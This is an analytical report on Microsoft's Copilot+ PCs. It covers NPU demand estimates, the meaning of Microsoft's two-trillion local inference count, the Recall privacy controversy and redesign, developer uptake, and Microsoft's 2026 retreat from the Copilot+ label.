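The most useful evidence would be sales of two versions of a business laptop with the same screen, memory and storage, one with a 13 TOPS NPU and the other with a 48 TOPS NPU. At equal prices, buyers who don't care about the NPU will take whichever is in stock, so sales would be weak evidence of demand for the faster one. If the faster version costs $80 more and a third of buyers still choose it, those buyers probably value something about it, whereas if nearly all buyers choose the cheaper version, few think the faster one is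 worth the extra $80.

Real pairs of laptops are rarely so well matched, because their chips also differ in processor speed, graphics and battery life. Analysts could reduce this problem by comparing many pairs from Intel and AMD and estimating how much buyers pay for each feature. Manufacturers and large resellers have the necessary sales records but seldom publish sales by model.

A count of the laptops on offer would also help. Analysts could then rearrange the model given earlier to find *d*, the fraction of buyers who insist on a Copilot+ PC, from *s*, the fraction of laptops on offer that qualify:

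d = (Copilot+ share − s) ÷ (1 − s)

If Copilot+ PCs have a 40 percent share, *d* is about 8 percent when 35 percent of the laptops on offer qualify, and about 33 percent when only 10 percent do. The count of laptops on offer would have to give more weight to models that manufacturers can supply in large numbers. Even then, the result would understate demand if manufacturers had added qualifying models because customers asked for them.

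Purchasing documents could show the motive more directly. Public bodies in many countries publish the specifications they send to suppliers. A requirement for a 40 TOPS NPU, particularly one that rules out cheaper bids, would be evidence that the buyer chose the NPU deliberately, unless it had copied the specification of a laptop it already intended to buy.

Sales timing offers another test of whether the features mattered to buyers. AMD and Intel machines had been on sale for months when the main rollout of their Copilot+ features began at the end of March 2025. If the features mattered, sales of those machines should have risen in the following weeks compared with similar laptops that weren't Copilot+ PCs, after allowing for changes in price and stock.

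## How much the on-device AI is used

Microsoft's main evidence that people use the AI hardware in their PCs is a count of more than two trillion local inferences a month. A single webcam effect could produce that total if 50 million laptops each used it for about 22 minutes of video calls a month. Reviewers and owners who have written about Copilot+ PCs tend to like one or two of the AI features and ignore the rest. Developers of other programs were slow to use the NPU.

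### What the NPU runs and what starts it

A feature that keeps running a model for hours after a single click can produce thousands of times as many inferences as one that runs a model only when a person asks for something.

Windows Studio Effects, a set of camera and microphone effects, belongs to the continuous group. Microsoft's *Windows Studio Effects Overview* lists background blur, automatic framing, portrait light, creative filters, an eye contact effect that makes speakers appear to look at the camera, and Voice Focus, which filters out background noise. The camera effects work on the front-facing camera, and only if the laptop's maker has installed the right driver. Once a user turns on an effect, it typically applies in most apps that use the camera or microphone, according to Microsoft's *What is Windows Studio Effects?*.

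To blur a background, a model has to work out which pixels belong to the person, and the answer changes whenever the person moves. *Real-Time Background Image Blurring* (May) describes a Microsoft sample program that does this on live video at 30 or more frames a second. The sample shows that one run per frame, or 108,000 an hour at 30 frames a second, is a realistic design. Studio Effects may work differently. It could, for example, run the model on every second frame and reuse the result for the next. Voice Focus may need more runs than blurring does. Noise-removal networks commonly process sound in slices of 10 or 20 milliseconds, and 20-millisecond slices would mean 180,000 runs an hour.

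Live Captions processes sound continuously while someone is talking. If it processed half a second at a time, it would run its AI model 7,200 times an hour. Games can require far more runs. Thurrott's *Snapdragon X Copilot+ PC* describes Automatic Super Resolution, which lets the laptop draw a game at a lower resolution and then sharpens the picture. This may make an unplayable game playable. At 60 frames a second, with one run per frame, the feature would run its model 216,000 times an hour.

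Windows also uses the NPU to index files in advance for semantic search, which looks for similar meanings rather than matching words. A search for "holiday costs" can therefore find a document called "Lisbon budget". A model converts each passage or picture into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for items with similar meanings. When someone searches, the model converts the query in the same way and Windows finds the closest vectors. A laptop with 10,000 files averaging five passages each would need 50,000 runs of the model to build the index, and each search would then add only one.

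Recall, which keeps a searchable record of what has appeared on the screen, also runs in the background, but only for people who have turned it on. If it saves six screenshots a minute and runs four models on each, that makes 1,440 model runs an hour.

Other features run only when the user asks for them. Click to Do can copy text from an image, summarize what is on the screen or turn a paragraph into a bulleted list. The relight tool in the Photos app changes the lighting in a picture. Microsoft says an agent in Settings responds to complaints such as "my mouse is too small" by suggesting which setting to change.

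Several of these features share the same models. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes one component that creates pictures, one that separates foreground from background and enlarges images, one that removes objects and fills in the gap, and a small language model called Phi Silica. Microsoft updates them through Windows Update, separately from the rest of Windows. Some similar-looking tools don't use the NPU. Thurrott found in 2024 that Cocreator in Paint used it, but Remove Background and Image Creator didn't.

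One request can still take many runs. Picture generators usually start from random noise and clean it up in steps, running the same model at each step. A picture made in 20 steps takes 22 runs, including one to process the description and one to produce the finished image.

Phi Silica, an on-device language model, powers parts of Click to Do and can rewrite and summarize text in Word and Outlook without the cloud, according to Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM*. Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica* reported that the model had 3.3 billion parameters and generated about 27 tokens a second when Microsoft announced it in 2024. In that version, the NPU processed the prompt but the CPU generated the answer, so some local AI on a Copilot+ PC didn't run on the NPU.

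The run counts below are illustrations based on these assumptions.

| Feature | What starts it | Possible number of model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Background blur | The user turns it on once, and it then applies to every call | 108,000 an hour |
| Voice Focus | The user turns it on once, and it then applies to every call | 180,000 an hour |
| Automatic Super Resolution | The user starts a supported game | 216,000 an hour |
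| Live Captions | The user turns it on, and it runs while someone is talking | 7,200 an hour |
| Semantic search index | Windows builds it in the background | 50,000 for the first index |
| Recall | The user opts in once, and it runs while the PC is in use | 1,440 an hour |
| Image creation | The user asks for a picture | 22 a picture |
| Phi Silica | The user asks for a summary | 1 to 200 a summary, depending on what counts as a run |

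### What two trillion inferences amount to

As Millward reported it, Microsoft's total came without a definition of an inference or a breakdown by feature. The count depends heavily on that definition. Suppose Phi Silica writes a 120-token summary. Microsoft could count that as one inference, because the user made one request, or as 120, because a language model normally runs once for each token. According to Microsoft, Phi Silica also uses speculative decoding, in which a smaller model suggests the next tokens and the main model checks them. If the smaller model suggests four tokens at a time and the text advances by three on average, the summary takes 40 rounds. That makes 160 runs of the smaller model and 40 of the main model, for a total of 200.

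The table below assumes that Microsoft counts one inference per video frame and that all two trillion inferences come from one camera effect running at 30 frames a second.

| Machines | Inferences per machine per month | Video calls needed per machine per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 100,000 | 56 minutes |
| 50 million | 40,000 | 22 minutes |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 11 minutes |

If 31 to 67 million Copilot+ PCs are in active use, as estimated earlier, the inference total works out to 17 to 36 minutes of background blur per PC each month. Running two effects at once, each with its own model, would halve that time, and running a model on only every second frame would double it. The total may also include other computers, since some Studio Effects work on PCs with slower NPUs. Across all 1.6 billion active Windows devices, it would average 1,250 inferences per device each month, or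 42 seconds of background blur.

These averages are calculated as if everyone used the effect equally, which is unlikely. An office worker who spends five hours a week on video calls with the blur on would generate about 2.16 million inferences in four weeks. About 930,000 such people, less than 2 percent of the owners of 50 million machines, could produce all two trillion even if the other 98 percent never used a local model.

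If Microsoft counts every frame as an inference, the same arithmetic suggests that heavy use of Studio Effects is rare. If half of the 50 million machines belonged to office workers who used the background blur for five hours a week, those workers alone would generate 54 trillion inferences a month, 27 times as many as Microsoft reported. Plenty of office workers do spend that long on calls, but Teams and Zoom have their own background blur, and many people may never have opened the Windows version. If Microsoft instead counts a whole call as one inference, each of the 50 million owners would have to make an implausible 40,000 calls a month to reach two trillion. So the total almost certainly includes a lot of small, automatic steps.

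The figure is not comparable to the number of questions people ask a chatbot. A chatbot query is a deliberate request whose answer may take hundreds or thousands of tokens, while a camera inference can process as little as one thirtieth of a second of video of someone sitting at a desk.

Tokens aren't a fair comparison either, because the models differ so much in size. If the camera model needs half a billion arithmetic operations per frame, its 40,000 monthly inferences on one laptop add up to 20 trillion operations. Phi Silica, with 3.3 billion parameters, needs about 6.6 billion operations per token, so the same amount of arithmetic would produce roughly 3,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. At the speed reported in 2024, Phi Silica would write them in just under two minutes.

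An hour of blur also requires little computation for a 40 TOPS chip. On the same assumption, 108,000 frames take 54 trillion operations, which the NPU could do in about 1.4 seconds if it reached its rated peak. An NPU can therefore run for much of the working day with most of its capacity unused.

The two trillion figure shows that Windows PCs run local models routinely and on a large scale. If Microsoft published it regularly with a fixed definition, it would also show whether use was growing. To show how many people benefit, Microsoft would need to publish how many people use each feature each month, and separate the features people start themselves from those Windows runs in the background.

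### Recall

Recall was the most ambitious of the original Copilot+ features and caused Microsoft the most trouble. It lets people find something they have seen on their PC by describing it, even if they have forgotten which program or website it was in. For example, searching for "the green sofa" could bring up a shop's page from three weeks earlier.

When Recall is turned on, Windows saves a snapshot of the active screen every few seconds and whenever the content of the active window changes, according to Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall*. Pureinfotech's *Windows Recall* gives the interval as about five seconds and names some of the models that analyze each snapshot, including a screen region detector, which finds separate blocks of text and pictures, and an optical character recognizer, which turns images of words into searchable text. Windows stores the results in a database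 on the PC, which people can search in ordinary language.

#### The objections of May and June 2024

When Microsoft presented Recall on May 20, 2024, it planned to turn the feature on by default on new Copilot+ PCs. Tom's Hardware's *Total Recall*, published within days of the announcement, called the feature "the only Copilot+ AI feature that matters" and "a huge privacy risk". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked Microsoft what safeguards it had in place.

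Microsoft stressed that Recall's snapshots stayed on the PC, which kept them off Microsoft's servers but didn't protect them from someone who got into the PC. Windows Central explained that Recall had no strong protection of its own once a user had signed in, and that its data was encrypted only if the drive was. Drive encryption helps if a thief takes a laptop that is switched off, but after the owner signs in, Windows decrypts files for any program running under the owner's account, including malware.

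The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that an early version of Recall kept the text it read from the screen in an ordinary database file, which a program with access to the user's files could copy. In early June another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data and searched it automatically.

Recall increased what an attacker could take from an infected PC, although Microsoft's defenders pointed out that malware could already steal files and record what people typed, so an infection was serious with or without Recall. Ordinary spyware mostly captures what happens after it arrives. With Recall, an attacker who had access for a minute could take months of messages, medical records and bank balances, including things the owner had since deleted. An abusive partner who knew the owner's password could do the same without technical skill.

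#### The delay and the redesign

On June 7, 2024, Davuluri announced changes to Recall in a post titled "Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs". Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on. Owners would have to set up Windows Hello, which recognizes a face or fingerprint, and confirm that they were present before they could look through their snapshots. Microsoft also promised to encrypt the search database.

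Six days later, Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch and said it would go first to testers in the Windows Insider program. The first Copilot+ PCs went on sale the following week without Recall, their best-known feature. A preview for Insiders arrived in late November, according to *Windows Recall* (2024), a Computerworld analysis of the privacy questions.

By then Microsoft had rebuilt how Recall stored data. According to Microsoft, snapshots and the database are always encrypted, and the PC's TPM protects the keys, which are tied to the owner's Windows Hello identity. Recall decrypts data only when needed and does so inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor's virtualization features isolate from the rest of Windows. A filter that is on by default uses the NPU to look for sensitive information.

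The redesign addresses Beaumont's finding directly, because a program that copies the database now gets encrypted data and can't obtain the keys just by running under the owner's account. It protects less against someone who knows the owner's PIN, which Windows Hello can accept as a fallback, and filters can miss material they are meant to exclude. Someone who sends a Recall user a private message still has no way of knowing that the user's PC may save a picture of it.

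In April 2025, 11 months after first demonstrating Recall, Microsoft began releasing it to the public along with Click to Do and improved Windows search. Microsoft promoted all three as ways of "making it easier to pick up where you left off".

#### Apps that block Recall

Some developers of privacy-focused apps still didn't trust Recall. In May 2025 Signal, the encrypted messaging service, changed its Windows app to block screenshots by default. It used a setting intended for copyrighted video, which makes the window appear blank in any screenshot. Signal users could therefore no longer take ordinary screenshots of their own conversations unless they turned the protection off.

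In July, the web browser Brave also said it would block Recall by default, according to Thurrott's *Copilot+ PC*. Recall already skipped private browsing windows, so Brave had Windows treat all the browser's tabs as private. Users could still take screenshots and could allow Recall in the settings.

One small browser's decision to block Recall affects few people, but it shows how much Recall depends on other companies. People spend much of their PC time in a browser. If Recall can't capture that activity, it will likely miss many things they would want to find again.

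The October 2026 total gives a rough ceiling on the number of regular Recall users, although it doesn't separate Recall from other kinds of search. At 1,440 model runs an hour and 120 hours of computer use a month, one Recall user would generate 172,800 inferences a month. If Microsoft counted all of them, about 12 million regular users would account for the full two trillion, with none left for video calls or other features. The true number of users must be well below that, unless Microsoft counts inferences differently or Recall analyzes fewer snapshots than assumed here.

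### What reviewers and owners report

The first reviews came out when Copilot+ PCs had few exclusive features. At the end of June 2024, without Recall, they had three built into Windows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's Copilot+ PC exclusive features are a bad joke*. The article is a fair guide to what the first buyers got, but it predates semantic search and Click to Do.

Windows Central's *Microsoft's Copilot+ has been here over a year* found two features worth having, Click to Do and Studio Effects. It said the rest seemed designed to show off, though it was unclear to whom. It also qualified its praise for Studio Effects, because Nvidia had offered similar effects for years and Google had a version for Chromebooks without an NPU. The British consumer group Which? used a Samsung Copilot+ PC costing about £1,200 for a week and also had mixed results, with some of the AI features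 falling short.

Some complaints about Copilot+ PCs concern Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which doesn't need the NPU. In *I spent a fortune on a Copilot+ PC*, Vivek (2026) wrote that the assistant had "barely earned a place" in a daily routine, despite the laptop's AI hardware and Copilot key. A survey of whether owners use "the AI features" will not separate the assistant from the features that do need the NPU.

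Microsoft is partly responsible for the confusion. In *Copilot+ PCs suck, but they don’t, but that’s irrelevant*, posted the evening before the October 2026 event, mniehaus (2026) pointed out that a Copilot+ PC "doesn't do Copilot". The blogger, who has long experience of both the Arm and x86 models, called them great PCs with some nice features but an underwhelming AI experience overall. People had come to expect something like ChatGPT or Claude, and the blogger thought the hardware wasn't powerful enough to provide it.

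These are individual opinions, mostly from technology writers, so they can't show what share of owners use a feature. But unlike most owners, reviewers go looking for new features, so if they found little reason to keep using them, typical owners probably don't use them more. The main exceptions are probably people with a particular need. Live translated captions could matter a lot to someone who attends meetings in a foreign language, and voice control could matter even more to someone who can't use a keyboard.

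Organisations could learn much more from their own laptops. Windows' Task Manager shows how busy the NPU is, and an IT department could log this for a few hundred employees over a month, with their knowledge, and compare the log with a short survey. If the NPU was active almost entirely during video calls, the organisation would know that the main benefit was more efficient webcam effects, which might still be worthwhile but is less than Microsoft advertised.

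### Other companies' programs

Microsoft put NPUs into PCs first, arguing that developers would write programs for them later. At the launch, several programs besides CapCut could already use them. The video editor DaVinci Resolve could use the NPU to pick out a person or object in a clip, and the DJ program djay Pro could use it to separate a song into vocals and instruments. These demanding jobs suit an NPU well, but they are useful mainly to people who edit video or mix music.

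Progress after that was slow. In April 2025 a developer wrote in Strathweb's *Using Phi Silica in Windows App SDK on a Copilot Plus PC* that the machines' AI capabilities had been "more than underwhelming" because few programs could use the NPU. The post was otherwise optimistic and presented Phi Silica as a milestone, since the model comes with Windows and developers can call it from their programs instead of finding, shrinking and distributing one themselves.

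A developer who wants a program to summarize emails can send the text to Phi Silica through Windows, without paying per token or writing separate versions for Qualcomm, Intel and AMD chips. But the program also needs another way to summarize emails on PCs without Phi Silica, which in 2025 were nearly all PCs.

Developers can build the local and cloud versions of a program together. Microsoft has described a document-processing system that uses Phi Silica on the PC and an OpenAI GPT model in the cloud, and chooses between them based on conditions at the time. Both paths follow the same logic, so the program behaves similarly on either. The approach works technically, but a developer who has already built the cloud version may see little reason to add a local one unless cloud costs or privacy are a concern. At Build 2026, Microsoft also extended its on-device language model to PCs with capable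 GPUs, so such a program could run locally on more machines.

Even sympathetic coverage in October 2026 treated widespread use of the NPU as still to come. *Microsoft's AI Laptop Chip Is Finally Getting Something To Do* (Anderson, 2026) described a plan for Copilot to organize files, troubleshoot problems and write code with help from models on the PC. The additional NPU use was therefore expected to come from Microsoft's own assistant, more than two years after the company began asking other developers to support the chip.

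### Whether useful AI goes unnoticed

Microsoft executives have described local AI that works without attracting attention, which offers an answer to the lukewarm reviews. In the Q&A that The Rundown AI made with Microsoft, Davuluri gave Recall as an example of AI that runs in the background. Steven Bathiche, who founded the Microsoft team behind much of the AI in Windows, said the NPU could save power by running AI processes in the background alongside the CPU and GPU.

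Copilot+ PC owners may benefit from the NPU without knowing it. An owner may find the right document on the first try because Windows indexed it by meaning, or get another half hour of battery life because the NPU handled the background blur. Neither benefit would come up in a review of "AI features". Similarly, people rarely think about the software that corrects the colors in their phone's photos, and they would probably say they don't use AI when they take a picture.

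Recall runs in the background, but it is an awkward example of background AI because people had to decide whether to turn it on, and many had strong opinions about it. The reaction in 2024 suggests that owners want to know about background AI when it records what they do.

The argument also makes it too easy to claim success, because outsiders can't tell whether an unnoticed feature is useful or just running. Microsoft could test this by turning semantic search off for a random group of volunteers and measuring how long they take to find files, or by comparing battery life on long calls with background blur running on the NPU and then on the CPU. A clear difference would be better evidence that the AI is useful than a high inference count.

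## What became of the label and the NPU requirement

In 2026 Microsoft stopped selling new Surface computers under the Copilot+ name and let GPUs and CPUs run some of the AI work it had reserved for NPUs. Copilot+ PC is still a technical category, and Microsoft lists features that require one. Davuluri also used the term for the adoption figures in October. But buyers can no longer rely on the name to find a qualifying machine, and developers can reach many PCs outside the category.

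### Local AI on GPUs and CPUs

At Build on June 2, 2026, Nadella told developers that their AI software could now use the whole range of GPUs in Windows PCs, according to a PCMag article reposted by APH Networks. The reporter noted that Microsoft promoted AI heavily at the conference but didn't mention Copilot+ PCs. The only person who brought up Copilot+ features with the reporter was a protester, who pointed to the backlash over Recall.

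Nadella was talking about Windows ML, which runs models that developers supply themselves. Microsoft also extended its Windows AI APIs, which let programs use models that Microsoft supplies. According to Microsoft's Build post, the language model built into Windows could now run on "capable" discrete GPUs, which have their own memory. Video Super Resolution, which sharpens video, could run on CPUs. A new speech recognition function worked on both NPUs and CPUs, at first only in English. All of this was in public preview.

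A graphics card can be the better processor for a language model because its memory is usually faster. A laptop's memory limited the 3-gigabyte model in the earlier example to 40 tokens a second. The same model could generate up to 160 tokens a second on a card whose memory delivers 480 gigabytes a second.

The June release let developers build their own functions on the same kind of local model that Recall and Click to Do use, but it didn't bring those two features to gaming PCs. According to Morales, the GPU option needed the Windows App SDK, a developer toolkit, and an experimental test version of Windows with Developer Mode turned on. In September, Signal65 still described the AI APIs as "expanding" across CPUs, GPUs and NPUs.

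At Build, Microsoft also announced Aion 1.0 Plan, a model with 14 billion parameters that will come with Windows on "capable devices", a term the post doesn't define. If Microsoft stores each weight in 4 bits, the weights alone will take up 7 gigabytes. That is almost half of the 16 gigabytes of memory in a basic Copilot+ PC, before counting Windows, other programs and the text the model is processing. Some Copilot+ PCs may therefore have too little memory to run it comfortably, however fast their NPUs are.

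### New Surfaces without the label

In May 2025, Microsoft still put the label in the headline when it launched new Surfaces. *Introducing all-new Surface Copilot+ PCs* (2025) quotes Kedar Kondap, who runs Qualcomm's PC chip business, on expanding "the Snapdragon Copilot+ PC ecosystem".

A year later, Microsoft's *Introducing new Surface devices built for business and AI acceleration* (2026) called the new business models "AI PCs" and didn't use the Copilot+ name. The May 19 post also announced a version of the 13-inch Surface Laptop for Business with 8 gigabytes of memory, due later in the year at $1,299.99, about $200 less than the cheapest 16-gigabyte version. Microsoft was selling low-memory Surfaces before it had tuned Windows for them, which Windows Central's *Microsoft promises to fix Windows 11 for 8GB PCs* described as putting the cart before the horse.

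On May 31 Microsoft announced the Surface Laptop Ultra, its most powerful laptop, again without the Copilot+ label. The machine has Nvidia's RTX Spark chip and up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Windows Latest reported that Ryan Shrout, the president of Signal65, later said Microsoft had privately confirmed that the Ultra had an NPU and would be a Copilot+ PC.

The gap between the Ultra and budget Copilot+ laptops is smaller than Windows Latest implied when it argued that the label would have undersold the Ultra by grouping a machine with 1,000 TOPS with laptops that barely reach 40. Nvidia's figure of one petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations a second, is a theoretical peak for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, according to a footnote in Microsoft's Build post about a desktop with the same chip. NPU ratings usually refer to 8-bit numbers. If doubling the precision halves the rate, and leaving out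 skipped operations halves it again, the comparable figure is about 250 TOPS. That is still about three times the rating of the fastest Qualcomm NPU, but the Ultra's chip is built mainly around its GPU. The Ultra qualifies as a Copilot+ PC because it also has an NPU, though that is probably not why most people buy it.

The consumer Surfaces followed on June 16. Microsoft's *Introducing the next Surface Pro and Surface Laptop* (2026) mentions "dedicated NPU silicon" but not Copilot+. Microsoft kept using the name longer in material for IT departments. In a July post, which a Windows forum reposted as *Surface for Business devices now available with Snapdragon X2 Series platforms*, it told business customers that Copilot+ PCs were among the things "reshaping enterprise computing".

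Microsoft confirmed the change in September, when two more Surfaces with Snapdragon X2 chips came out around Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit. Brett Ostrum, the corporate vice president in charge of Surface, told Bowden of Windows Central, "These are not called Copilot+ PCs." Ostrum added that the machines still met the requirements and that Microsoft was still focusing on local AI, according to *Microsoft is quietly killing the Copilot+ PC brand* (Huculak, 2026). Kondap said the name was originally meant to define hardware that could run AI features on an NPU, and that those features would continue, but "probably without just using 'Copilot+ PC' terminology now".

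According to Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026), Bowden noted that none of the Surfaces launched in 2026 had Copilot+ in their product names. Other PC makers had been dropping the label from product names and advertising for two years. Buyers had to search a machine's specification sheet to find out whether it qualified.

### Whether the technical category still exists

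Davuluri gave the 40 percent figure for Copilot+ PCs 13 days after the report of Ostrum's remarks. The two statements are compatible if Copilot+ PC is now a hardware class and no longer a product name. Shrout's account of the Surface Laptop Ultra fits this, since Microsoft apparently classified the laptop as a Copilot+ PC while advertising it as something else. Millward called the RTX Spark machines "Nvidia-Powered Copilot+ PCs". That is right about the hardware, although Microsoft and Nvidia had avoided the name when they promoted the machines.

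Microsoft's reference pages also treat Copilot+ as a hardware class. Microsoft's *Find Windows 11 specs, features, and computer requirements* defined Copilot+ PCs in May 2026 as "a class of Windows 11 AI PCs" and listed 17 features that need an NPU of at least 40 TOPS "to function as intended". The Malaysian version, Microsoft's *Find Windows 11 specs, features and computer requirements*, covers PCs that, like the 8-gigabyte Surfaces, have a 40 TOPS NPU but too little memory or storage to be Copilot+ PCs. Programs can still run AI models locally on these PCs, but their owners don't get Click to Do or the improved Windows search.

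The $1,299.99 and $1,499 versions of the business laptop belong to the same product line, but only the one with more memory can qualify as a Copilot+ PC. Without the label, a shopper may easily miss this difference.

The table combines these pages with the changes announced at Build.

| Feature or function | Hardware it needs |
|---|---|
| Recall, Click to Do, improved Windows search, the agent in Settings | A Copilot+ PC |
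| Relight in Photos, Generative fill in Paint | A Copilot+ PC with a Snapdragon X chip |
| Background blur, automatic framing, standard eye contact, Voice Focus | An NPU of 10 TOPS or more |
| Windows' built-in language model, used by other programs | A suitable NPU or, in preview, a capable discrete GPU |
| Video Super Resolution, used by other programs | A suitable NPU or, in preview, a CPU |
| Speech recognition, used by other programs | An NPU or a CPU, both in preview |
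| Aion 1.0 Plan | "Capable devices", not defined |

The requirements keep changing. In May, the specifications page limited Automatic Super Resolution, which sharpens games, to Snapdragon machines. By late September, TechSpot reported in a headline that it now worked "on Intel Copilot+ PCs, too". Microsoft was still extending Copilot+ features to more machines in the month it confirmed that it had dropped the Copilot+ name from its own PCs.

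Microsoft's announcements in October and November put less emphasis on the NPU. The opening summary of Davuluri's October 7 post, reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, describes hardware ranging "from always-on mini desktop PCs to deskside supercomputers". It says Copilot will use local models but gives no minimum NPU rating, memory or GPU. Later that month, Bowden described the new features as an evolution of Copilot+ PCs and said they would run on the PC or in the cloud as needed. If the cloud can take over when a PC isn't powerful enough, Microsoft can offer a feature widely without a strict hardware minimum, although weaker PCs will do less of the work locally.

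Microsoft's list of Davuluri's posts shows the same shift. Three of the four titles from 2024 include "Copilot+ PCs", but none of the five from 2026 do. The November 3 post is about improving Windows on PCs with 8 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a Copilot+ PC. The November 17 post for the Ignite conference is titled "Building Windows for the next era of work".

### Why Microsoft dropped the name

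One explanation is that the label had served its purpose. In June, Windows Latest wrote that almost every Windows laptop on sale qualified as a Copilot+ PC, which had "quietly deflated" the meaning of the brand. A label that applies to almost every laptop doesn't help buyers choose one. Kondap's comment about the name's original purpose also fits this explanation, because a name for a hardware minimum becomes less useful once manufacturers routinely meet that minimum.

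But the hardware wasn't as common as Windows Latest claimed. If Copilot+ PCs were a little over 40 percent of the laptops being built for business in October, more than half still didn't qualify. Windows Latest also wrote that "practically every modern premium laptop" was a Copilot+ PC by late 2024, but Nadella said at the time that they made up 15 percent of premium laptops in the United States. The explanation works better for Surface. Most of the recent Surface models met the standard, so the label did little to distinguish them, and it would have drawn attention to the cheaper models that didn't meet it.

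The other explanation is that the name put buyers off. Bowden blamed Recall, whose security problems had "pretty much tarnished" the brand, and thought Nvidia had avoided the name deliberately. TechSpot called the September comments "a tacit admission" that customers hadn't responded to the idea of PCs as AI devices.

The timing gives this explanation some support. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, says Microsoft began backing away from its Copilot+ advertising campaign in late 2024. Only a few percent of new PCs qualified at that point, so widespread adoption of the hardware can't have been the reason. Microsoft kept using the name in Surface launches until at least May 2025, which suggests it backed away gradually.

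Microsoft was also removing the Copilot name from software, which the spread of NPUs can't explain. In a test version of Notepad, it replaced the Copilot icon with a pen icon and left the AI writing tools unchanged, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Begins Removing Copilot Branding From Windows 11 Apps*. It was removing Copilot buttons from the Snipping Tool, Photos and Widgets too. Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly scraps plans to bring Copilot to notifications and settings* attributed the wider effort to complaints that AI was bloating Windows.

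Yet Microsoft made the Copilot assistant a centerpiece of its October event, so it evidently still considered the name usable. Confusion may have been a bigger problem than dislike, since the Copilot assistant doesn't need a Copilot+ PC. Windows Central's *ASUS’ Zenbook A16 shows why Microsoft must rethink Copilot+ PC branding* argued in spring 2026 that uncertainty about what a Copilot+ PC was would "cause more confusion than it will drive sales". The article praised several of the NPU features but raised the concern that the name was holding them back.

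Microsoft's partners had their own commercial reasons not to emphasize the label. Nvidia has spent years building its RTX brand and would gain little by advertising a new chip under Microsoft's brand. In June 2024, only PCs with Qualcomm chips carried the Copilot+ label. After Intel and AMD joined the category, Qualcomm was helping to promote a label its rivals could also use.

On the evidence so far, problems with the name explain the retreat better than the spread of qualifying chips does. The retreat began too early for the chips to have caused it, and Microsoft was also pulling back from the Copilot name in its apps. The spread of the chips probably made the decision easier, because by 2026 manufacturers no longer needed a badge as a reason to build such machines.

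Nobody has published a direct test of whether the label discouraged buyers. An online shop could run one by showing visitors the same laptop at the same price, with "Copilot+ PC" in the listing for a random half of them. Comparing how often each group bought the laptop would show whether the label discouraged buyers or had no effect.

### What an adoption figure counts now

While Microsoft used the Copilot+ name consistently, counting machines sold under it gave roughly the same answer as counting machines that met the standard. These counts now differ, and GPU support adds others. Consider an imaginary company with 1,000 PCs:

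- 150 are laptops that it bought with the Copilot+ label.
- 200 are newer laptops that meet the standard but don't have the label.
- 50 are laptops with a 40 TOPS NPU and only 8 gigabytes of memory.
- 100 are desktops with powerful graphics cards and no NPU.
- 500 are older PCs with neither an NPU nor a powerful graphics card.

The company's adoption rate then depends on the question.

| What is counted | PCs | Share |
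|---|---|---|
| Sold under the Copilot+ name | 150 | 15% |
| Meet the 2024 standard | 350 | 35% |
| Have an NPU of 40 TOPS or more | 400 | 40% |
| Can run Windows' language model on an NPU or GPU | 450 | 45% |
| Can run local speech recognition on an NPU or CPU | Up to 1,000 | Up to 100% |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that the language model needs a full Copilot+ PC or a capable graphics card, and the last row on the assumption that the older processors are fast enough.

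Davuluri's figure most likely counts business laptops that meet the standard, with or without the label, because a count of labelled machines would leave out Microsoft's own latest laptops. But Microsoft may have counted every laptop with a fast enough NPU, including those with too little memory to meet the standard. If 42 of every 100 business laptops had a 40 TOPS NPU and 5 of those had only 8 gigabytes of memory, the share would be 42 percent by that count and 37 percent under Microsoft's published rules. The difference could grow if the memory shortage leads manufacturers to build more laptops with 8 gigabytes.

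The same problem could affect comparisons over time. Suppose Microsoft announces in 2027 that 55 percent of new business laptops are ready for hybrid intelligence. If 10 of those percentage points come from laptops that qualify only because of their GPUs, the share comparable to this year's figure is 45 percent. Microsoft has redefined a category before, when it declared in October 2025 that every Windows 11 PC was an AI PC.

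GPU and CPU support also makes the monthly total of local inferences harder to interpret, because the total could grow quickly while NPU use stayed flat. If a million older PCs without NPUs each used their CPUs to transcribe 10 hours of meetings a month, and the model ran twice a second, they would add 72 billion inferences a month, or 3.6 percent of the two trillion Microsoft reported.

Even a count of capable PCs would overstate how many are ready to use a model. According to Microsoft's Build post, Windows downloads the models behind the AI APIs only when a program on the PC requests them. A desktop with a suitable graphics card may never receive the language model if its owner doesn't install a program that uses it. Microsoft could count the PCs that have downloaded each model and those that have run it in the past month, which would show more about adoption than the label did.

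The number of PCs with a fast NPU will still matter for work that runs all day on battery power, such as video effects and live captions. It matters less to a developer adding a summarizing tool to a program for desktops, who can now also count PCs with graphics cards, many of which were in use before the first Copilot+ PC went on sale.
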